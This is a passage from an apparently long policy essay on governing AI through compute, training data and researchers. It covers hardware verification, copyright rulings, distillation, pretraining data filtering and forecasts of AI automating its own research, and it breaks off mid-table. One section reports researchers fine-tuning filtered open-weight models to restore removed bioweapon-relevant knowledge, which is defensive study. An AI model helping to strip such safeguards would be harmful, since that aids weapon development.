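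Regulators also disagree about which way to move a threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP. Raising a threshold as training runs grow keeps the burden on the few largest developers. Barnett's argument, however, implies that thresholds must fall as methods improve in order to keep a particular capability under control.

### Which hardware measures exist

Ansari examined 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and rated how close each is to working. The table gives a selection.

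| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity metering, site inspections, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registers, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, remote off-switches |
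| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several governments have signed electronically |

A chip register would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record who owns it from manufacture to destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than 14 nm, so new chips would need to be registered at only a small number of sites.

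To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains secure circuits that could support such a check.

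Location checks can't show what a chip is doing. Cloud companies can partly infer this from power use and network traffic, and in cooperative settings software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. A treaty between rivals would need stronger evidence, such as readings from a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations. One design for a built-in off-switch would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, so space on the chip is a minor obstacle compared with time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

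If the companies started in 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. By then, China might be close to mass-producing advanced chips with its own machines. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. The research therefore has to begin well before any government decides to use it, which is the most persuasive part of Barnett's case for acting early.

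### Congress and the Chip Security Act

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could require location signals or only periodic audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably complains that inspections should be random or at short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

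The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing.

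Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. Bloomberg, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, described this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as xAI put into its first Colossus cluster. Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang's first appearance before Congress that week. Because the requirement is a company policy and not a legal duty, Nvidia could drop it more easily.

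The act was still pending on 3 December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with a bill giving Congress more oversight of chip exports and another restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment. Scott's backing for the measures was new, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance as high as 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

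If the act passes in December 2026 and the department takes the full year it is allowed, the requirement will take effect about two and a half years after the bill's introduction. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. The anti-smuggling law would therefore create some of the mechanisms Barnett wants but leave out the largest training clusters.

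### Whether cheap models will catch up

Limiting compute makes little sense if developers with small budgets will soon match the frontier anyway. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper computing (1.4 times a year) and better methods (2.8 times a year). The comparison uses each model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text:

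loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP, adjusted for better methods. More compute reduces only the first term. Each tenfold increase cuts that term by 30 per cent, so further increases help less as the term shrinks. The table applies the formula to two developers who both start with 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Years | Leader's advantage in compute | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
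| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then closes, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from becoming widespread. They suggest governments may have to monitor far more systems or regulate data, algorithms and research breakthroughs.

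They also give reasons to doubt the forecast. There is a limit to how well any model can predict a fixed body of human text, so returns from training on it have to diminish. But developers increasingly train models through trial and error or on synthetic data, where extra compute may keep improving them. A small lead may also decide who wins a contest such as hacking against defence. The evidence from real models is mixed. Models that are cheap to run had moved closer to the best ones on a standard test, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive.

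Barnett can accept most of this argument, since the plan already treats algorithmic progress as nearly irreversible and includes limits on research. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" during which a few large developers are far ahead and rules can be more targeted. They disagree with Barnett about how to use that window, suggesting that a safety-minded organisation that invests heavily might have more time to study powerful systems before everyone has them. On Barnett's view, the same investment could produce a model that nobody can verifiably delete.

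Compute limits look worthwhile as a temporary measure if progress is near the lower estimates, but if progress is 60-fold, they would become ineffective almost as soon as governments agreed on them.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

A register of chips in large data centres would contain little personal information, and checking a chip's location would not reveal what it is computing. Other parts of the plan are more intrusive. Monitoring that distinguishes training from ordinary use might expose commercial secrets, and Barnett suggests that governments could enforce research limits by tracking and regularly interviewing researchers. As methods improved, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett concedes that governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

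The more serious worry is that whoever controlled a remote off-switch could threaten another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI developers. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Another suggestion is to publish the design of the monitoring circuits so that outsiders can check what they do.

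Legislators can avoid much of this danger by adopting a chip register and location checks but refusing to allow an off-switch. They would still have most of the information needed for a later restraint. Limiting the system to very large clusters would protect universities and small firms at first, though there would be pressure every year to change the size limit.

### Whether rivals would agree

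Barnett accepts that restraint must be international, because a state that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. China has little reason to welcome the current American approach. It denounced the three chip measures when members of Congress moved in July 2026 to put them into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. If the United States imposes tracking only on foreign buyers, Beijing will see it as another export control, which may make mutual inspection harder to negotiate.

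In reply, Barnett points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders might accept something similar for AI if they came to fear the technology more than the inspections. The precedent is encouraging about whether rivals would agree to monitoring, but less so about whether monitoring would work, because an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto a portable drive. Rival governments may also keep AI chips in military data centres that they would not want each other to enter.

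Some checks don't need the consent of the party being checked. Barnett mentions power infrastructure, supply-chain records and satellite images, the last of which Cottier and Bye used to study Huawei's campus. Governments could use these methods now to find large sites, and keep the harder negotiations for what happens inside them.

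## Training data: books, websites and what replaces them

Nobody could keep a register of training data, because anyone can copy a book or a web page, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. But developers are still limited by how much useful material exists and who may lawfully use it. Some researchers expected text to run out in the 2020s. Developers have since learned to make much of their own data, and have dealt with the legal limit mostly by paying.

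### Forecasts of running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long public human writing could supply ever larger training runs. The first version suggested that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. A 2024 revision put the most likely year for using up the whole stock of public text at 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, as a stand-in for the searchable web:

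250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on, but training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having three to five times as much. These two adjustments roughly cancel out. If 20 per cent is good enough and repetition makes it as useful as four times as much text, the 510 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 400 trillion. The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in just under four years.

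Finding more human text would not have helped for long. Private messages and closed social media might have delayed the date when text ran out by 18 months, but using them would have seriously harmed people's privacy. If 10 million people typed for eight hours a day, they would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

At first, training sets grew as forecast. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a training set of 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times what Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. But earlier Qwen models had generated trillions of those tokens, so the total no longer indicated how much human writing was left. Epoch AI, where the forecasters worked, had by then ranked power and chips above data as limits on growth.

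### What developers used instead

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating text or adding computer code made up for a cut of up to 75 per cent in the supply of text. A model learns less from each further pass, so developers also use models to rewrite the text. In a Moonshot AI test reported in *Kimi K2* (2025), a model answered 24 per cent of short factual questions correctly after ten passes through the original articles, and 29 per cent after one pass through ten rewritten versions.

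Synthetic data works best where software can mark the answers. The developer gives a model thousands of maths or programming problems, lets it try each one many times and reinforces the attempts that produce correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a hard American maths contest from 16 to 71 per cent. The model saw no human-written solutions during that stage, although it had learned from human text in pre-training.

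Where software can't check a model's work, developers pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write problems and grade answers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, but their suppliers' revenue gives a rough idea. According to a Reuters report of July 2025, Surge AI took in over $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. Their combined revenue was nearly four times Bengio and colleagues' figure for the computing cost of one frontier training run. Mercor, which recruits professionals for this work, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

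Researchers still disagree about whether a lack of data will slow AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several who expect a shortage of high-quality data, and others who reply that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from existing data. The answer probably differs by field, since a model can attempt a thousand programming problems overnight but one clinical trial takes years. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance quickly at tasks that are easy to verify, including much of AI research, while a lack of data slows it elsewhere.

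### Bought books and pirated books

The most expensive dispute over permission so far involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate sites. In 2024 it changed its approach and hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey sent publishers "an email or two" about licences, let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

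Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California examined each use of the books separately. US law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use", which courts judge by four factors.

| Factor | Training models | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Against |
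| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Ruling | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup considered training highly "transformative" because it used books to build a system that writes new text. The writers who sued did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had. They did object that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

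Judge Alsup rejected Anthropic's fair use defence for its pirated library because the company had planned to keep the books "forever", including those it would never use for training, and could have bought them. He also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, but only by spending more on staff writers, engineers and computing.

A trial over the piracy could have cost Anthropic up to $72 billion, because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work and the class action covered 482,460 works. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before legal fees. The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the deal on 20 July 2026. By then, claimants had come forward for at least 91.3 per cent of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery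 ever in a copyright case and reports that several people have appealed.

The settlement exceeded Anthropic's annual revenue, which was just over $1 billion according to the court record. But Anthropic was growing quickly and raised $13 billion from investors in September 2025, so the settlement was equal to less than 12 per cent of one funding round. Buying the books would still have cost far less. At an assumed price of $10 per used copy, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each work for about $5 million, a three-hundredth of the settlement.

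Under the settlement, authors can still sue over what Claude writes, anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards, and books outside the agreed list. They gained no control over training, which Alsup had already found lawful, though his ruling does not bind other courts.

### Other courts in the US, Britain and Europe

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Unlike Alsup, he thought a flood of competing works could defeat a fair use defence if authors proved it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before each court.

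That argument, known as market dilution, now matters in a much larger case. The Authors Guild and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023, and a judge in Manhattan is handling their claims with about a dozen others. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked in September for a decision without a trial and that outsiders have filed 56 briefs. OpenAI quotes some of these in its defence, including the US government's, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers assert 10.8 million works. At Anthropic's rate of $3,000 per work, OpenAI would owe $32 billion, less than its data centre campus in Abilene will cost. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic was paying for piracy and some of the 10.8 million works may not qualify for damages.

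The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a rival database. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held on 29 September that this was not fair use, since ROSS had copied the material to compete directly with its owner. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the summaries did not deserve copyright protection. ROSS's tool only retrieved passages and did not generate text, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to try the competition argument against generative AI almost at once. That argument seems more useful to newspapers than to novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about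 the news can take a newspaper's readers.

EU law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as copying that this exception can cover. Using news articles to answer a chatbot user's question is legally riskier. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports the view that Google's Gemini may infringe publishers' rights in this way. The opinion is advisory, and the court has not yet ruled.

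In Britain, Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training an image model, because it could not show that the training took place there. The High Court then held in November 2025 that the model was not an "infringing copy", as it did not store Getty's pictures. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models, which could reproduce song lyrics, did contain copies of them. As long as the law differs between countries, a developer can reduce its legal risk by choosing where to train.

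### Ten years of litigation over Google Books

Google began scanning library books in 2004, and the Authors Guild sued the following year. The two sides proposed a $125 million settlement in 2008, which a judge rejected in 2011. Google won on fair use grounds in 2013 and again on appeal in 2015. By then it had scanned more than 20 million books.

| Case | From complaint to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
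| Google Books (US) | 10 years, including appeal | Fair use |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS (US) | 6 years, including appeal | Not fair use |
| Getty v. Stability AI (UK) | Under 3 years | Mostly for Stability AI |
| Kadrey v. Meta (US) | 2 years | Fair use on the evidence offered |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | 10 months | Training fair, pirated library not |
| OpenAI cases (US) | Over 3 years so far | No ruling yet |

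Google kept scanning books despite the lawsuit, but the case affected what it could offer. The rejected settlement would have let Google sell access to whole out-of-print books, while the court victory covered search and short extracts. AI cases may have a similar result, with developers continuing to train models but paying more for data and limiting what those models reproduce. If a ruling took ten years, the models it concerned would also have been out of use for most of that time.

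### How websites restricted access

Website owners can act much faster than courts. A site's robots.txt file lists the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) its owner wants to keep out, though a crawler can ignore it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined C4 and other large training collections. In less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt to restrict about 5 per cent of the text, and terms of service restricted nearly 45 per cent. Robots.txt fully restricted over 28 per cent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4.

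Website restrictions have only a modest effect on when developers would run out of training text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, removing 5 per cent of all text brings that date forward by three weeks, and removing 45 per cent brings it forward by eight months. News sites and forums are among those that restrict the most, so developers lose recent and varied material first.

Many refusals also come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) studied a collection built from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose crawler obeys robots.txt, and still found rules naming that crawler in 353,000 robots.txt files. Owners probably added these rules after Common Crawl had archived their pages, which remain available in the archive.

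In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges them per visit. Large publishers can negotiate directly with developers, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. A frontier developer can afford such prices, but a university or a start-up might not be able to.

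### Learning from a rival's model

AI developers also object when rivals train on their models' outputs without permission. *DeepSeek-R1* shows why such distillation is attractive. DeepSeek trained the same mid-sized model separately in two ways. The model scored 47 per cent on the maths contest after practising on automatically graded problems, and 73 per cent after training on worked solutions from DeepSeek's stronger model. The second method used about 800,000 examples, which would cost $40,000 in total if each were 5,000 tokens long and the price were $10 per million tokens (both assumed figures).

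On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

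The second account is more plausible, since distillation can't replace the chips and skill needed to train a strong model in the first place. But distillation weakens export controls, because a company with few chips can benefit from computing that its rival paid for. American developers can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer uses and hide a model's reasoning. These measures take effect quickly, but they inconvenience honest customers, and a determined buyer can open new accounts. They also don't protect open-weight models.

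### Leaving dangerous biology out

None of these disputes was about safety, and a developer that pays for its books can still train a dangerous model on them. Removing dangerous text from the training data can do more for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched the unfiltered models on everything else tested.

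The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing material, as anyone could with an open-weight model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,400 books. That is over ten times more training than safeguards added after pre-training could resist. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, so filtering would give less protection in a model with web search.

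Other results are more modest. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the paper reports the result as a 33 per cent reduction in the model's margin over guessing. The unfiltered model did so little better than guessing that the test could not show much. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) reports that researchers then trained it on 110 human viruses and restored some of the missing ability, though its predictions about a virus it had not been trained on were only a little better than chance.

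Filtering is cheap, needs only the developer's consent, and still has an effect after an open-weight release, when the developer can no longer supervise how people use the model. It is therefore one of the better safety measures for open-weight models, at least while attackers lack the expertise or the data to reverse it. It does less for a frontier model that can search the web or work out the missing facts. Other developers can also skip filtering, so lasting protection would require every company that releases capable open-weight models to do it.

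A law could require that, but regulators would have trouble checking the training data. In the *Bartz* case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what had gone into its models and then took it back. Regulators could instead test the finished model by attacking it, as *Deep Ignorance* did. This test requires access to the model but not to the data.

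## Skilled researchers: migration, pay and automation

A company can copy a dataset in minutes, but it needs years to train a skilled researcher unless it hires one from another employer. Governments can reduce their country's supply of researchers much faster, by driving scientists out or refusing to admit them. Economists have found that the effects of both policies in the twentieth century lasted for decades. The shortage of human researchers in AI may not last that long, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research.

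### The chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, 26 of whom went on to work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) used patents to measure how the émigrés' arrival affected American invention.

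The study covers 166 patent classes in which German or Austrian academic chemists held US patents. It compares the 60 classes in which the émigrés had patented with the other 106. It counts only patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

| Research fields | Yearly patents per class before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigrés' fields | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| Other German chemists' fields | 218 | 249 | +30 |

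The émigrés' fields gained about 108 more patents a year than the others. Adjusting for each field's age, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to pool patents lowers the estimate to 75, or 31 per cent. The difference was close to zero before 1933 and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the average émigré was near or past retirement. Most of the increase came from Americans new to these fields, and established inventors did not become more productive.

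The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields where the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, and estimated an even larger increase of 71 per cent. But when they allowed each field to follow its own earlier trend, many of the yearly effects were no longer statistically significant. The method also can't rule out that something else, such as wartime demand, helped the same fields after 1933.

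The estimate's size is another reason for caution. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes adds up to 4,500 a year, or more than 170 for each émigré professor. Some patents count in several classes, and younger refugees worked in the same fields, so the estimate probably reflects a migration of far more than 26 people.

New researchers can also crowd out existing ones. Moser and colleagues cite a study that found American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields moved to the United States, possibly because journals had limited space. AI researchers similarly compete for computing power, so a company that hires more of them without buying more chips may gain little.

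### The American quotas of the 1920s

Laws passed in 1921 and 1924 limited immigration to the United States by nationality and sharply reduced arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe. Congress exempted professors and students, but *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) estimates that the country still lost 1,164 scientists from these regions between 1925 and 1955, about 38 a year. Roughly two-thirds of them would have come as students or professors, so the laws seem to have discouraged many people they did not bar.

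After the United States introduced immigration quotas in 1924, American scientists produced 30 per cent fewer patents in the fields where Eastern and Southern Europeans had been prominent, relative to other fields, and output there stayed low through the 1950s. Patents that the scientists kept out by the quotas would have produced account for only about 6 per cent of the loss. Most of the rest came from American-born scientists, because fewer of them worked in these fields and those who did patented less. Canada had no such quotas and no such decline, so the fields were probably not declining everywhere.

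Part of the decline in science may have come from a shortage of labour in the industries that used scientific research. The Canadian comparison cannot rule this out, because Canada did not lose immigrant factory workers either. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that patenting fell by 11 per cent among American inventors who were more exposed to the general loss of immigrants, and by 15 per cent in the more exposed counties. Firms that depended on large workplaces were affected most.

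The quotas lasted until 1965. Together, the two cases suggest that migration changes a country's research mainly through the people migrants attract, teach and work with. The effect is therefore large and lasting, but slow.

### Hiring and pay at AI companies

According to Barnett, relatively few people can meaningfully advance the AI frontier. But Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly.

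Universities cannot have trained most of these people in response to the boom, because a doctorate typically takes about ten years from the start of university. The companies must have hired mainly from one another, from universities and from neighbouring fields such as physics and software engineering.

Salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing a model, according to a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Doubling every researcher's pay would therefore raise a company's total costs by only about a third, which may be worth it to get ahead of a rival. Across the industry, higher pay mostly moves existing researchers between companies. It can attract newcomers from other fields within months, but increasing the number of trained researchers takes years.

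Hiring also brings in tacit knowledge, which is why Chinese recruiters offered foreign chip experts large bonuses. But Barnett points out that if a government tried to restrict AI research, researchers could move to countries that refuse to monitor them.

### The $100,000 visa fee

American companies bring in many skilled foreigners on H-1B visas, which employers must apply for. The United States issues 65,000 of these a year and another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). On 19 September 2025 President Trump used a proclamation to impose a $100,000 payment on certain new applications, without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment.

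The $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas survived in court for about nine months. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid*). The administration then tried the slower route of regulation. *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would charge $103,265 and was open for public comment until 24 September.

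Trump also extended the original measure for another year on 18 September 2026, although the court's order still blocked it. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration introduced further limits on hiring skilled foreigners at the same time.

A $100,000 fee is a small obstacle for a frontier developer, since it is about the price of three H100 chips. A start-up or a small safety research group would find it much harder to pay, so the fee favours the companies that are already ahead.

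The fee's indirect effects could be larger. A president can announce a visa rule in a day and a judge can void it within a year, so students choosing where to spend the next ten years have to guess what the rules will be by the end of that time. The immigration quotas of the 1920s deterred even students who were exempt. If the fee has a similar effect, the United States will lose some researchers even if the courts never let the government collect it again.

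### How AI could speed up its own development

Migration and pay matter less if AI systems take over researchers' work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better methods produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better methods. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances, which works against this loop.

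The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop shows whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. It would if:

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better methods > 1

The return to research is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI methods have both been roughly tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Its elasticity is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds around seven points to the index. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

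At that rate, one year's improvement in methods makes AI good enough to supply the extra research effort needed for the next year's improvement. If the rate is lower, companies have to make up the difference with more people and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the index has actually increased productivity by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent produce a roughly fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

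The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as another estimate they cite suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to 7 per cent and the same 9 per cent would be enough. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year while methods improve threefold, the threshold rises to 23 per cent.

### What could stop the acceleration

An AI system that proposes ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10 per cent for final training runs, according to an estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. If experiments can't run faster, untested ideas will pile up. Some new methods also work well only in very large training runs, so they depend on further growth in computing.

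People could also be a bottleneck if AI writes code well but is poor at choosing research questions. Data could be one too, especially in fields where software can't check the answers.

The gains from even rapid progress on one part of the work may soon run out. Suppose that two processes each use half of a developer's computing, and AI cuts the computing that one of them needs by 90%. The total falls from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement in that process can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in such spurts, speeding up and then stalling until AI gets better at the remaining part.

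Better AI also brings in revenue that companies can use to buy more chips, which could relieve some of these shortages, but only as fast as chipmakers can expand. If research were automated, companies now limited by their supply of skilled people would therefore probably be limited by computing power instead.

### How much of the research AI does

AI's contribution grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

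| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months |
| Claude's research decisions compared with people's | Better 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models |
| Productivity gain reported by technical workers in a survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

Cunningham and colleagues collected the last three figures. The comparison of research decisions is the most important of the three for the future, because many people expected AI to lack judgement about what to try next.

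The best evidence on the overall speed of research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses confidential information to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

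Anthropic said that most of the evidence METR had found most informative could help other developers, and removed it from the public version. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the published conclusion. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when development is going twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

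### Forecasts of fully automated research

METR's finding led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to predict much earlier dates. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

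| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher expected |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 |
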